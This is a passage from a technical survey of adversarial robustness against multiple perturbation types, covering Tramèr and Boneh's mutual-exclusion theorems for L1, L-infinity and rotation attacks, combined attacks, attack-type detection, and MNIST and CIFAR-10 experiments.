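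With the two-valued x0, the rule that checks |x0| has a union accuracy of 94.9% in every row except the first. The normal x0 is the better predictor on clean data (99.87% against 95%), but at 95% of the theorem's budgets no classifier can average more than 58% with it. Because the normal x0 ordinarily varies by a third, a value that the attacker has moved from around +1 to around −0.9 is hard to distinguish from a natural −1.

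The size of that noise sets how sharp the L1 threshold is. When ε∞ = 0.06, ε1 = 1.9, and the L-infinity attacker can also move x0, the ceiling is Φ(0.02/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in x0. The ceiling is 52% for σ = 1/3, 84% for σ = 0.02, and above 99.9% for σ = 0.005. In the last case, the rule that checks |x0|, with its cutoff lowered to 0.92 to allow for the noise, reaches a union accuracy above 99.8%. So the sudden drop appears whenever the noise in the concentrated feature is small compared with the part of the gap that the attackers fail to close, not only when the feature has exactly two values.

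Sharp thresholds can also appear against a single attacker on normally distributed data. *Robust Classification Under Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) considers an attacker who may change a limited number of coordinates. Its classifier discards the coordinates that aren't robust and computes a truncated inner product, a weighted sum that omits extreme terms. In some of its examples, the attacker's budget determines whether a classifier can neutralize the attack completely. The paper's upper and lower bounds on the error meet as the number of dimensions grows, provided the noise is uncorrelated across coordinates. In the toy distribution, adding dimensions doesn't sharpen the L-infinity limit in the same way, because the combined strength of the spread-out features stays at α.

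### Recognizing which attack was used

The rule that checks |x0| first decides which kind of attack could have produced the input, then applies the classifier that resists that kind. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, propose this two-stage design for real images. Their pipeline, PROTECTOR, assigns each input a perturbation type and passes it to a classifier trained against that type alone. Using a toy task, they argue that adversarial examples of different types form different distributions, so they can be distinguished. They also argue that an attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the first stage and fooling the second.

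The running example has this trade-off at ε1 = 1.9. To make the input pass as clean or L-infinity-attacked, an L1 attacker must leave |x0| at 0.94 or above, and can't also change the sign of x0. If the attacker does change the sign, the input goes to the sum classifier, which a budget of 1.9 hardly affects. At ε1 = 1.94 the trade-off disappears, because a single perturbation can change the sign and still leave |x0| at 0.94.

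At the budgets of Theorem 1, nobody can tell whether r∞ or r1 produced an input, because both turn the data into the same mixture of inputs. Even someone who knows the distribution exactly would guess right only half the time. A proof that the two attack types form different distributions must therefore assume different data, different budgets, or attackers who can't use both r∞ and r1.

Reducing a budget is enough to tell the attacks apart when x0 takes only two values, because x0 then distinguishes an incomplete L1 flip from the L-infinity attack with certainty. It helps very little when x0 is normal with standard deviation 1/3. At ε∞ = 0.06 and ε1 = 1.9, the attackers can limit the accuracy of any guess about the attack type to 52%, the same as the ceiling on classifying the inputs. Identifying the attack is nearly equivalent to classifying the input here, because an input with a positive-looking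 x0 and a negative-looking sum is either a positive example under the L-infinity attack or a negative example under the L1 attack.

Whether recognising the type of attack helps on images depends on whether attacks at the usual budgets leave traces that the natural variation among clean images doesn't hide. Experiments by Maini and colleagues suggest that they often do. On MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% against the union of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. It also did better against a wider set of attacks that included spatial and recolouring ones.

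Tramèr and Boneh had pointed out a simple case of this idea. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a classifier can check for black edges, use a model trained against rotations if it finds them, and use a model trained against L-infinity attacks otherwise. This gives the lowest average risk possible with these two models. The union risk may still be higher than either model's risk against its own attack, since an attacker who can choose the method succeeds on any input that either model gets wrong. The model they trained on both attacks at once didn't learn to make this check, which they say may hint at a limitation of adversarial training.

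Some defences look for tampering so that they can refuse to answer, rather than to choose a classifier. Suppose a rule for the toy distribution answers only when the sign of x0 and the sign of the sum agree. On clean data it answers correctly 94.9% of the time and refuses almost all the rest. At the full budgets of Theorem 1, an attacker can make it answer wrongly on only about 5% of inputs, because both signs must be wrong and neither attack can flip both. However, an L-infinity attacker can make it refuse about 95% of inputs. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this rule, because the theorem only considers classifiers that always output a label.

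*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) disputes the widely held view among researchers that detection is easier than robust classification, and warns that claims about detectors are hard to assess. Detection has no strong evaluation guidelines or benchmarks like those for robust classifiers, and no long-standing baseline comparable to adversarial training. One can calculate the worst attack against a rule exactly on the toy distribution, but the measured accuracy of a pipeline of neural networks depends on how hard the evaluators tried to fool both stages with the same perturbation.

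## Attackers who combine both perturbations on one input

So far the attacker has had to choose either an L1 or an L-infinity perturbation for each input. A real attacker could use some of each, for example by adding faint noise to a whole photograph and then changing a few of its pixels a lot. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack. They prove that against linear classifiers it is no stronger than the separate attacks. They also prove that there can be budgets at which some nonlinear classifier resists each attack separately, but no nonlinear classifier resists the affine attack.

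### Splitting the budgets

The combined attacker picks a number β between 0 and 1 for each input, then adds together

- an L-infinity perturbation with budget β · ε∞
- an L1 perturbation with budget (1 − β) · ε1

Setting β to 1 or 0 gives one of the single attacks at full strength, so the combined attacker is never weaker than one who picks the better single attack. In the running example, β = 1/2 lets the attacker move every coordinate by 0.03 and add a perturbation of L1 norm 1 wherever it does the most damage.

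The attacker can use any perturbation on a straight line segment between a point of the L1 ball and a point of the L-infinity ball. These perturbations form the convex hull of the two balls, which contains both of them. By contrast, perturbations in the capped L1 attacks that Shirian and colleagues tested must obey both limits at once.

### Why a mixture gains nothing against a linear classifier

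Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3 states that, for a linear classifier, the robust risk against the combined attacker equals the union risk. At full strength, the L-infinity attack lowers y·g(x) by A = ε∞‖w‖1 and the L1 attack lowers it by B = ε1‖w‖∞. Scaling a budget down scales the damage down in proportion, so a mixture lowers y·g(x) by at most

βA + (1 − β)B

This is a weighted average of A and B, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If neither single attack can change the classifier's answer on a given input, no mixture of them can. The argument requires no assumptions about the data and works for any pair of Lp norms.

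For instance, the compromise classifier from the running example, with w0 = 3.1 and s = 1, has an average y·g(x) of 6.1 when x0 equals y. The L-infinity attack lowers this average by 6.19, the L1 attack lowers it by 6.20, and an even mixture lowers it by an amount between the two.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, give the same fact in geometric form. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so if both balls around an input lie on one side of it, their convex hull does too. By Croce and Hein's formulas, with the budgets of the running example, the union of the balls contains every L2 perturbation up to size 0.063, while the hull contains every one up to 0.35.

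Claim 3 also holds for a nonlinear classifier that is linear within the two balls around each data point. It can fail when the classifier is nonlinear inside them.

### A nonlinear classifier that resists the separate attacks

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 11 gives an example of this failure. It uses the same distribution with at least 200 spread-out features, α = 2 and p0 = Φ(2) ≈ 97.7%, so that x0 and the sum of the other features predict the label equally well. The budgets are ε∞ = 3/√d and ε1 = 3. Since η is now 2/√d, the L-infinity budget is 1.5η, or three quarters of what Theorem 1 requires. (At Theorem 1's own budgets no classifier resists even the separate attacks, so a combined attack would have nothing left to break.)

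The classifier is

f(x) = sign( 3·sign(x0) + Σ (2/√d)·xi )

Let X be the sum on the right multiplied by the label. Each of its d terms has mean 4/d and variance 4/d, so X is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Without an attack, the score in the direction of the label is 3 + X when x0 equals the label. The two attacks change this score as follows.

- The L-infinity attacker can move x0 by at most 3/√d, which is 0.21 for d = 200, and so can't change its sign. Moving each spread-out feature by 3/√d lowers X by d · (2/√d) · (3/√d) = 6. The score is then X − 3.
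- The L1 attacker pushes x0 just past zero, which costs slightly more than 1 and turns the +3 into −3. Each unit of the remaining budget of almost 2 lowers X by only 2/√d. The score is then about X − 3 − 4/√d.

The attacks fail on the same inputs, those where X is large enough, so the union accuracy is close to

0.977 · Φ(1/2 − 2/√d)

which rises towards 67.6% as d grows. Tramèr and Boneh state a figure of at least 65% for every d from 200. Their calculation has the L1 attacker spend 2 on x0 and 1 on the other features, although just over 1 is enough to change the sign of x0. With the better attack, the accuracy at d = 200 is 62.6%, and it reaches 65% only at about d = 740. A small change repairs the proof. If the weight on sign(x0) is 3 − 2/√d instead of 3, the two attacks do equal damage and the accuracy at d = 200 is 65.1%.

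The weight is about 3 because that value balances the two attacks. With a weight of c, the L-infinity attack leaves roughly X + c − 6 and the L1 attack leaves roughly X − c, and these are equal at c = 3.

On clean data x0 is always +1 or −1, so replacing it with sign(x0) changes no prediction, and accuracy stays at about 99%. With the linear score 3x0 + Σ (2/√d)·xi, an L1 attacker who uses the whole budget of 3 on x0 lowers the score by 9. With sign(x0), changing x0 lowers the score by at most 6, and the rest of the budget has to go to the spread-out features, where it has very little effect.

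### The combined attack erases both signals

At these budgets the combined attacker takes β = 2/3, which gives an L-infinity budget of 2/√d = η and an L1 budget of 1. The perturbation is

r = [−x0, −yη, …, −yη]

An attacker who combines both perturbations sets x0 to 0 and shifts the mean of every spread-out feature from yη to 0. Regardless of its label, every attacked input then has x0 = 0 and draws from a standard normal distribution for its other features, so no classifier is right more than 50% of the time.

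The same thing happens in the running example with β = 1/2. The positive example (+1, 0.50, −0.20, …) and the negative example (−1, 0.44, −0.26, …) both become (0, 0.47, −0.23, …). Since x0 is never 0 in clean data, a value of 0 reveals that an attacker altered the input, but not which label it started with.

The accuracy of the classifier in Theorem 11 falls well below 50%. The L-infinity part of the perturbation can also push x0 slightly, enough to move it from 0 to the wrong side. x0 then contributes −3 to the score, while X has dropped by 4. The table compares this classifier with two linear classifiers that use the same spread-out term, for large d. The scores are for inputs where x0 equals the label, and the accuracies are over all inputs.

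| Term for x0 | Score after L-infinity | Score after L1 | Score after the mixture | Accuracy, separate attacks | Accuracy, any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3·sign(x0) | X − 3 | X − 3 | X − 7 | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| 3x0 | X − 3 | X − 6 | X − 4 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2x0 | X − 4 | X − 4 | X − 4 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Against both linear classifiers, the combined attack does an amount of damage between those of the two separate attacks, as Claim 3 requires. Against the nonlinear classifier, it does more damage than either attack alone, because changing the sign of x0 uses only a third of the L1 budget and the attacker can exchange the other two thirds for L-infinity noise.

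Claim 3 also explains why no linear classifier could have replaced the nonlinear one. A linear classifier with 65% union accuracy would also have 65% accuracy against the combined attacker, but no classifier exceeds 50% against that attacker.

### Half the perturbation, applied twice

An attacker who can change only one signal gains little by erasing it, since the other still gives the right answer most of the time. The proof of Theorem 1 therefore needs attackers who flip a signal, which takes a perturbation twice as large. Combined attackers can erase both signals, so they use only half of each budget in Theorem 1.

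This makes the combined attack far cheaper when ε∞ is below 2η. The attacker needs β = η/ε∞ to centre the spread-out features, which also moves x0 by η. The L1 part must cover the remaining 1 − η, so the attack succeeds when

(1 − η/ε∞) · ε1 ≥ 1 − η

The table gives the L1 budget that is enough to limit every classifier to 50% accuracy in the running example, for attackers who use one perturbation type per input and for attackers who combine both.

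| ε∞ | L1 budget, separate attacks | L1 budget, combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.88 | 1.29 |
| 0.06 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 0.05 | 102 | 2.43 |
| 0.045 | 152 | 2.91 |
| 0.04 | 202 | 3.88 |

At ε∞ = 0.045 and ε1 = 3, the budgets of Theorem 11 scaled to η, the rule that adjusts the sum by the sign of x0 still has a union accuracy of about 73%. An attacker who combines both perturbations reduces every classifier's accuracy to 50%.

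The two columns agree at 0.06, where ε∞ = 2η, because the best mixture there is an even one, which requires the same L1 budget as separate perturbations. Suppose an L-infinity perturbation of a positive example and an L1 perturbation of a negative example produce the same input. The gap between the two clean examples is then the first perturbation minus the second. Half of that gap is an even mixture, which a combined attacker may use to move both examples to their midpoint. At every other ε∞ in the table, an uneven mixture requires a smaller L1 budget.

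Tramèr and Boneh's affine rule makes the attacker give up some of one budget to use the other. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) objects that this "unreasonably constrains" the attacker, and instead adds L-infinity noise to a rotated or shifted image without scaling either down. Adding both perturbations at full strength would also make the attacker stronger on the toy distribution. With budgets of 0.03 and 0.97, no mixture allowed by the affine rule moves x0 by more than 0.97, so sign(x0) keeps its 95% accuracy. At full strength, the two perturbations together move x0 by exactly 1 and centre the other features, which again leaves no classifier above 50%. Claim 3 also fails when both are added at full strength, because a linear score then loses A + B instead of a weighted average of A and B.

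### Measurements on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh tested a combined attack on a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255 for L1. They had trained the network using whichever attack did more damage to each image. The combined attack alternates between updating the L-infinity and L1 perturbations. On 1,000 test images, the network's accuracy was 61.1% against the union of the separate attacks and 58.0% against the combined attack.

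They conclude that combining Lp perturbations is no stronger than choosing between them, as Claim 3 would predict for a network that is nearly linear close to the data. The gap of 3.1 points, or 31 images, is tiny next to the collapse of the nonlinear classifier in Theorem 11, but it may be an underestimate. The figure for the union comes from the best of several attacks with many restarts, while the combined figure comes from a new attack that has to search over two perturbations together and may miss adversarial examples, which would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

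No later paper seems to have repeated this measurement directly, but Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, provide indirect evidence. They took a CIFAR-10 network already trained against L-infinity attacks and trained it for three more epochs on L1 and L-infinity attacks, with several pairs of budgets ranging from (ε∞ = 16/255, ε1 = 6) to (4/255, 24). They kept the product of the two budgets constant, so the convex hull of the two balls always contained L2 perturbations up to about 0.62, while their union contained them only up to 0.13 for the first pair and 0.44 for the last. If the networks resisted only perturbations inside the two balls, their L2 robustness should have varied with the pair. The curves of accuracy against L2 budget were instead similar for all pairs, as one would expect if the networks resisted mixtures roughly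 as linear classifiers do. However, L2 perturbations of that size are only some of the possible mixtures, and the experiment did not include an attack that searches over all of them.

Later work on combined attacks has mostly studied other kinds of perturbation. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) applies several kinds in sequence, including semantic ones such as changes of hue, and searches for the most damaging order. The order does not matter when an attacker only adds an L1 and an L-infinity perturbation, because the sum is the same either way.

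## Related proofs for rotations and for L2 perturbations

The proof of Theorem 1 works because two attacks turn examples of opposite classes into the same inputs. Other pairs of perturbations can do this too, at least approximately. Tramèr and Boneh proved an approximate version for L-infinity noise and small rotations. Several other papers prove similar-sounding conflicts between two kinds of robustness, but most of them show only that gaining one kind requires giving up some of the other.

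### A rotation as a change of position

For their Theorem 2, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features of the toy distribution in a two-dimensional grid, like the pixels of an image. The spread-out features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing, and a small rotation or shift matters only because it moves x0. The attacker's budget is the number N of grid positions where x0 may end up. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

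The theorem uses the noisy, normally distributed x0 because a classifier could easily find a two-valued x0 after a rotation by searching the grid for the one value that is exactly +1 or −1.

Each attack is easy to resist alone. A rotation doesn't affect a classifier that ignores the N positions and adds up the remaining features, and L-infinity noise hardly affects sign(x0). In the running example, with the noisy x0 and N = 49, the calculated error is 0.14% for the first classifier under rotation and 0.24% for sign(x0) under L-infinity noise of 0.06. Theorem 2 states that, for an L-infinity budget of 2η, every classifier has an average risk of at least

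1/2 − O(1/√N)

where O(1/√N) is a quantity that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √N.

### Hiding x0 and putting another feature in its place

The L-infinity attacker flips the spread-out features as before. To complete the argument, the rotation has to flip x0, which is harder than it was for the L1 attacker because a rotation can only rearrange existing values. Tramèr and Boneh's attacker does this in two moves.

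The first move swaps x0 with the feature at a randomly chosen one of the N positions (possibly its own). Tramèr and Boneh compare the resulting distribution with a hybrid distribution that has no x0, where all d + 1 features are spread-out ones with mean yη. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If an input is equally likely to come from either of two distributions at distance Δ, no method can identify its source with accuracy above 1/2 + Δ/2.

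After the first move, the total variation distance is of order 1/√N. At any given input, the ratio of the swapped inputs' probability density to the hybrid's is an average of N terms, one for each position. Each term measures how much better the value there fits x0 than a spread-out feature. Under the hybrid distribution the terms are independent with mean 1, so their average falls below 1 about half the time. After the swap, one term comes from the real x0, which raises the sum of the terms by a constant on average. But the sum varies randomly by about √N, so the chance that the average falls below 1 drops only by order 1/√N, and this drop equals the total variation distance.

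An x0 from the opposite class would be hidden equally well, so a positive example after the first move looks almost the same as an example with a negative x0, positive spread-out features and the same random swap. The second move undoes the swap as if x0 were negative. The attacker picks one of the N positions, with probability proportional to how well its value fits a negative x0 rather than a spread-out feature, and moves that value to position 0.

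With α = 2, d = 200 and N = 49, a negative x0 has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. About ten of the 48 other values fall between −1.5 and −0.5 by chance, so the attacker can choose from many values that could pass for a negative x0. If the input had been of the second kind, this move would recover its distribution exactly. The two kinds are nearly indistinguishable, and applying the same move to both can't make them easier to tell apart, so the result is within O(1/√N) of the flipped distribution.

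The two moves together may shift three features, but the budget limits only where x0 ends up. A real shift moves the whole grid at once, so the attacker can't choose separately where x0 goes and what replaces it. This makes little difference, because the attacker can choose the shift based on the value it brings to position 0.

The rest of the proof repeats the sum from Theorem 1. The cancellation is no longer exact, so the two accuracies add up to at most 1 + O(1/√N). Tramèr and Boneh's printed proof ends with 1 − O(1/√N), which is a sign error. No bound below 1 can hold for every classifier, because a constant guess has a total of exactly 1. The theorem has the correct sign.

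### How many positions the attacker needs

The theorem doesn't specify the required size of N, so Tramèr and Boneh worked out a case with d ≥ 200, α = 2 and N = 49. The classifier sign(x0) has an error of at most 8% against the L-infinity attack, and the classifier that ignores the 49 positions has an error of at most 5% against the rotation. For any single classifier, the average error over the two attacks is at least about 42.5%. A classifier that is right 92% of the time under the L-infinity attack can therefore be right at most about 23% of the time under rotation.

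The 42.5% is a numerical estimate from 100,000 random samples, not a proved bound, but a direct calculation agrees with it. At d = 200, the distance between the swapped inputs and the hybrid distribution is about 0.065 if x0 has the right sign and 0.084 if it has the wrong sign. Subtracting half the sum of these distances, about 0.075, from 0.5 gives 0.425. Comparing the two kinds of swapped input directly, instead of through the hybrid, raises the lower bound to about 43%. The true minimum could be higher, since the proof uses one fixed rotation attack and a real attacker can adapt to the classifier.

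The same calculation for the running example, again with the noisy x0, gives the following lower bounds.

| Largest shift in each direction | N | Lower bound on average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 49 | 40.6% |
| 7 pixels | 225 | 45.6% |
| 15 pixels | 961 | 47.9% |
| 49 pixels | 9,801 | 49.3% |

The grid is about 100 × 100, so the last row allows x0 to move almost anywhere on it. Even in that row, the bound stays below 50%, which is why Tramèr and Boneh call these perturbations "nearly" mutually exclusive.

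### Noise on top of a rotation

Mixing scaled-down L1 and L-infinity perturbations does not help an attacker against a linear classifier, but mixing a rotation with L-infinity noise can. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 4 shows that if all the classifier's weights are positive and x0 has the largest, an attacker who mixes a rotation with the noise succeeds strictly more often than one who must choose between them.

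This is because a rotation's damage doesn't grow in proportion to its budget. For some inputs, moving x0 to a position right next to its original one does the most harm. An attacker with N = 49 then needs only 2 of the 49 positions and can use the other 96% of the budget for noise. The proof constructs an input where each attack alone removes almost the whole score, so the mixture easily changes the sign.

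*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* combines the two perturbations at full strength and proves a stronger result for the toy distribution with its original two-valued x0. With an L-infinity budget of 2η and N = d/8 (1,250 positions in the running example), no linear classifier without a bias term exceeds 50% accuracy, as long as η is at least 1/√d and there are at least 24 features. The paper suggests that deep enough networks might still do better than chance, citing its experiments on images.

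Depth would not help much on the toy distribution. An attacker can move x0 to a random one of the 1,250 positions, add a random amount of up to 0.06 to it, and shift every other feature by 0.03 so that its mean becomes 0. The only evidence left about the label is then a slight excess of values near +1 or near −1, which the noise in the other features almost hides. By calculation, no classifier can exceed about 54% accuracy against this attack. So the images in those experiments must contain something that the toy distribution lacks.

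### Two concentric spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved a conflict between L2 and L-infinity robustness in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), before Tramèr and Boneh and on different data. One class is a sphere of radius r1, and the other is a sphere of radius r2 > r1 with the same centre. The data has no noise, and a classifier that checks the input's L2 norm makes no mistakes on clean data.

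They measure the robustness of a decision boundary by its reach, the smallest distance between the boundary and any data point. They regard the decision axis, the set of points equally far from both classes, as the most robust boundary for the norm that measures the distance. For L2 the decision axis is the sphere halfway between the two classes, with radius (r1 + r2)/2. For L-infinity it has a different shape, because the points within a given L-infinity distance of a centre form a cube instead of a ball, and the corners of a cube in many dimensions are very far from its centre.

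Consider the top of the inner sphere, the point (0, …, 0, r1), and place a cube on it that touches the sphere with the middle of its bottom face. Let the cube grow until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. Its centre is then equally far from both spheres in L-infinity, so it belongs to the L-infinity decision axis. With n coordinates, the centre is at a height above the inner sphere of

Δ = ( −2r1 + √( r1² + 3r2² + n(r2² − r1²) ) ) / (n + 3)

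which shrinks like 1/√n. An L2 attacker who starts from the top of the inner sphere needs to move only this far to reach the boundary. The theorem is that the two decision axes differ, and that the L2 reach of the L-infinity axis is smaller than that of the L2 axis by a factor of order √n. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks to resist L-infinity attacks on the spheres, and found that they became easier to fool with L2 attacks as the dimension grew.

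For r1 = 1 and r2 = 2 the formula gives these numbers:

| Coordinates | L2 reach of the L2 axis | L2 reach of the L-infinity axis, at most | L-infinity reach of the L2 axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.152 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.005 |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. This claim is much weaker than mutual exclusion, and the spheres don't quite support it. The last column, (r2 − r1)/(2√n), is the largest L-infinity reach any boundary can have, because the points on the two spheres in the direction (1, 1, …, 1) are only (r2 − r1)/√n apart in L-infinity, and any boundary has to pass between them. The sphere halfway between the classes therefore has the best possible reach in both L2 and L-infinity. With 10,000 coordinates, it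 classifies every input correctly against L2 attacks up to 0.5 and L-infinity attacks up to 0.005, so its average risk is zero at any smaller budgets.

A defender who picks the L-infinity axis therefore gives up L2 robustness, while one who picks the L2 axis gives up nothing in this measure. Only one class loses this robustness, because the L-infinity axis comes close only to the inner sphere. Tramèr and Boneh mention symmetry between classes as an advantage of their own distribution.

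Weak spots are rare even on the inner sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say that most of the L-infinity axis approaches the inner sphere as the dimension grows, but this seems true only near the coordinate axes. In a random direction with 10,000 coordinates, the calculated radius of the L-infinity axis is about 1.46, close to the halfway value of 1.5. Their attacker may start from any point on the spheres, so the rare points count fully, but they would barely affect robust accuracy averaged over random inputs.

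Some robustness always carries over from one norm to another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) compares classifiers by plotting error against the perturbation budget. Because an L1 perturbation of size ε is also an L-infinity perturbation of size at most ε, the L-infinity curve is never below the L1 curve. In the other direction, L1 robustness up to ε guarantees L-infinity robustness up to ε divided by the number of coordinates. If each attack can be resisted on its own, robustness to one can therefore exclude robustness to the other only if ε1 is strictly between ε∞ and ε∞ times the number of coordinates. In the running example, ε1 = 2 is well inside this range, which runs from 0.06 to 600.

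Göpfert and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve of error against perturbation budget. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the error curve. They placed points on both sides of a parabola, all at L2 distance 1 from it. The L2 error jumps from 0 to 100% at a budget of 1, while the L1 and L-infinity errors rise in steps because the points are at different distances from the parabola in those norms.

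### Trade-offs that leave a good classifier

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) give a result that more closely resembles Theorem 2 in *Can we have it all?*. They study rotations chosen at random instead of by an attacker. Their distribution also has a two-valued x0 that equals the label with probability p0, but each of the d other features has mean +2y/√d or −2y/√d, in a fixed pattern of signs. A rotation shifts this pattern around a circle and leaves x0 in place, like the centre pixel of a turned image. They choose the pattern so that any rotated copy differs from it in at least 3/8 of the positions.

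As a result, for some p0, the best classifier for upright inputs is right at least 97% of the time on them but at most 85% of the time on rotated ones, although a classifier made for any one rotation would also reach 97% on that rotation. On the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, shifting the spread-out features would make no difference.

Their Theorem 2 states that if a classifier's accuracy under L-infinity attack is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on randomly rotated inputs is at most δ · p0/(1 − p0). The proof applies Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to each rotation. It needs an L-infinity attacker who can flip the features of every rotated copy, and a budget of 4/√d is enough.

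This is not mutual exclusion, because the classifier sign(x0) has accuracy p0 against both. With p0 = 0.95, its average risk is 5%. The bound is also informative only for accuracies between about 94.7% and 95% under the L-infinity attack, because no classifier can exceed 95% and the formula gives a limit above 100% for accuracies below about 94.7%.

In their supplementary material, Kamath and colleagues refine the theorem and argue that for half-turns, high L-infinity robustness makes a classifier as bad as guessing on randomly rotated inputs. Their argument lets p0 approach 1/2 while the robust accuracy approaches 100%, which is impossible because the robust accuracy is at most p0.

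Their experiments show a substantial trade-off even so. A network trained against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 was right on 32.5% of randomly rotated images and on about 45% of images under an attack with budget 8/255. When they added random rotations of up to 180° to the training, the accuracy on rotated images rose to 53.9% and the accuracy under attack fell to about 33%. Both networks are far better than a constant guess, which would be right 10% of the time. (In most of their plots, Kamath and colleagues report how often a prediction stays the same instead of how often it is right. A constant guess would score 100% on both of those measures, so they can't reveal mutual exclusion.)

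In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) study shift-invariant classifiers, which give the same answer wherever an object appears. They prove that the margin of a linear shift-invariant classifier depends only on the average brightness of the image. They use this to prove that shift-invariant neural networks have adversarial examples even when the two classes are a white dot and a black dot on a grey background.

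With a grey value of 0, dots of +1 and −1, and 10,000 pixels, an L-infinity perturbation of 0.0001 is enough to erase the difference in average brightness. But a nonlinear classifier can use the sign of the sum of the largest and smallest pixels, which is also shift-invariant and withstands any L-infinity perturbation below 0.5. Shift invariance and L-infinity robustness are therefore compatible on this data. Theorem 2 covers the harder case of a noisy background, where values as extreme as the dot occur all over the grid.

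*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) argues that one kind of built-in symmetry, equivariance, makes networks less reliant on meaningless features and harder to fool, not easier. An equivariant network's output changes predictably when the input is rotated or shifted. Equivariance is weaker than invariance, since the network can keep track of where the signal is.

"Spatial" perturbations also include more than rotations and shifts. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained networks against L-infinity-type pixel attacks on three image datasets, then tested them against rotations and against small local distortions that move neighbouring pixels by different amounts. As they strengthened the training attacks by adding search steps rather than enlarging the budget, robustness to rotations tended to fall, while robustness to local distortions rose steadily on all three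 datasets. The model in Theorem 2 describes only the rotations, where a single strong feature moves to another part of the grid.

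## What trained image classifiers show

On the toy distribution, a classifier must use the concentrated feature to resist L-infinity attacks and the spread-out features to resist L1 attacks. If images work the same way, networks trained against one attack should use features that the other attack destroys, and no network trained against both should do well against both. Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 experiments with networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 give some support to the first prediction and contradict the second.

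### Threshold filters on MNIST

MNIST pixels range from 0 (background) to 1 (ink), and most are close to 0 or 1. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. The table gives accuracies on 1,000 test images. For each norm, they ran several attacks and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them.

| Network trained against | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three norms |
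|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| All three, using the worst attack on each image | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The second row comes from the way the network reads its pixels. The first layer of such a network slides small filters over the image, and each filter outputs a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, with negative results replaced by 0 (an operation called ReLU). In the L-infinity-trained network, almost all the filters have very small weights. Three of them have a single large weight, so each looks at one pixel at a time and computes either

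ReLU(a · (x − 0.3)) or ReLU(a · (x − 0.7))

where x is the pixel's value and a is a positive constant. The output is 0 up to the threshold and rises in a straight line above it. For a network that Madry and colleagues had trained against the same attack, Tramèr and Boneh give constants of about 0.6 and 1.34 for the two filters with threshold 0.3, and 0.86 for the one with threshold 0.7. With those constants, the three filters respond to a pixel as follows.

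| Pixel | Value | Filter outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Background, no attack | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Background, largest L-infinity change | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ink, largest L-infinity change | 0.7 | 0.24, 0.54, 0 |
| Ink, no attack | 1 | 0.42, 0.94, 0.26 |
| Background, L1 change of 1 | 1 | 0.42, 0.94, 0.26 |

The thresholds lie exactly at the limits of the L-infinity attacker's perturbations. A background pixel can rise to 0.3 and still register as 0 in all three filters, and an ink pixel can fall to 0.7 and still register in two of them. This is close to rounding, which removes L-infinity perturbations from two-valued features in the toy distribution.

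An L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can raise ten background pixels to 1, where these filters respond to them as they do to ink, or raise about 33 just past 0.3. Once the large-weight filters are active, they override the small-weight ones, so a few changed pixels can send a strong false signal to the rest of the network.

This fits the first prediction only loosely. The rounded majority vote on two-valued toy features was barely affected by an L1 budget of 2, so thresholding isn't fragile to L1 attacks in itself, and the later layers must also be sensitive to a few dozen wrong pixels. The undefended network is no better, with 12.4% accuracy under L1, so L-infinity training seems to have left an existing weakness in place. On the toy distribution, L-infinity training instead replaces a classifier that resists the L1 attack with one that doesn't.

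The network trained against L1 attacks had 78.5% accuracy under L1 attacks and 0.0% under L-infinity attacks. Tramèr and Boneh infer that networks trained against L1 or L2 attacks learned something other than thresholding, but they don't describe which features those networks use.

### Robustness that only seems to be there

The 12.1% figure depends on the choice of attack. Tramèr and Boneh's own gradient-based L1 attack left the L-infinity-trained network with 66.9% accuracy, while a gradient-free attack that uses only the network's predictions left it with 15.0%. On the undefended network, the gradient-based attack was stronger, leaving 13.0% accuracy compared with 72.1% for the gradient-free attack. This is the usual result, since gradients normally help an attacker.

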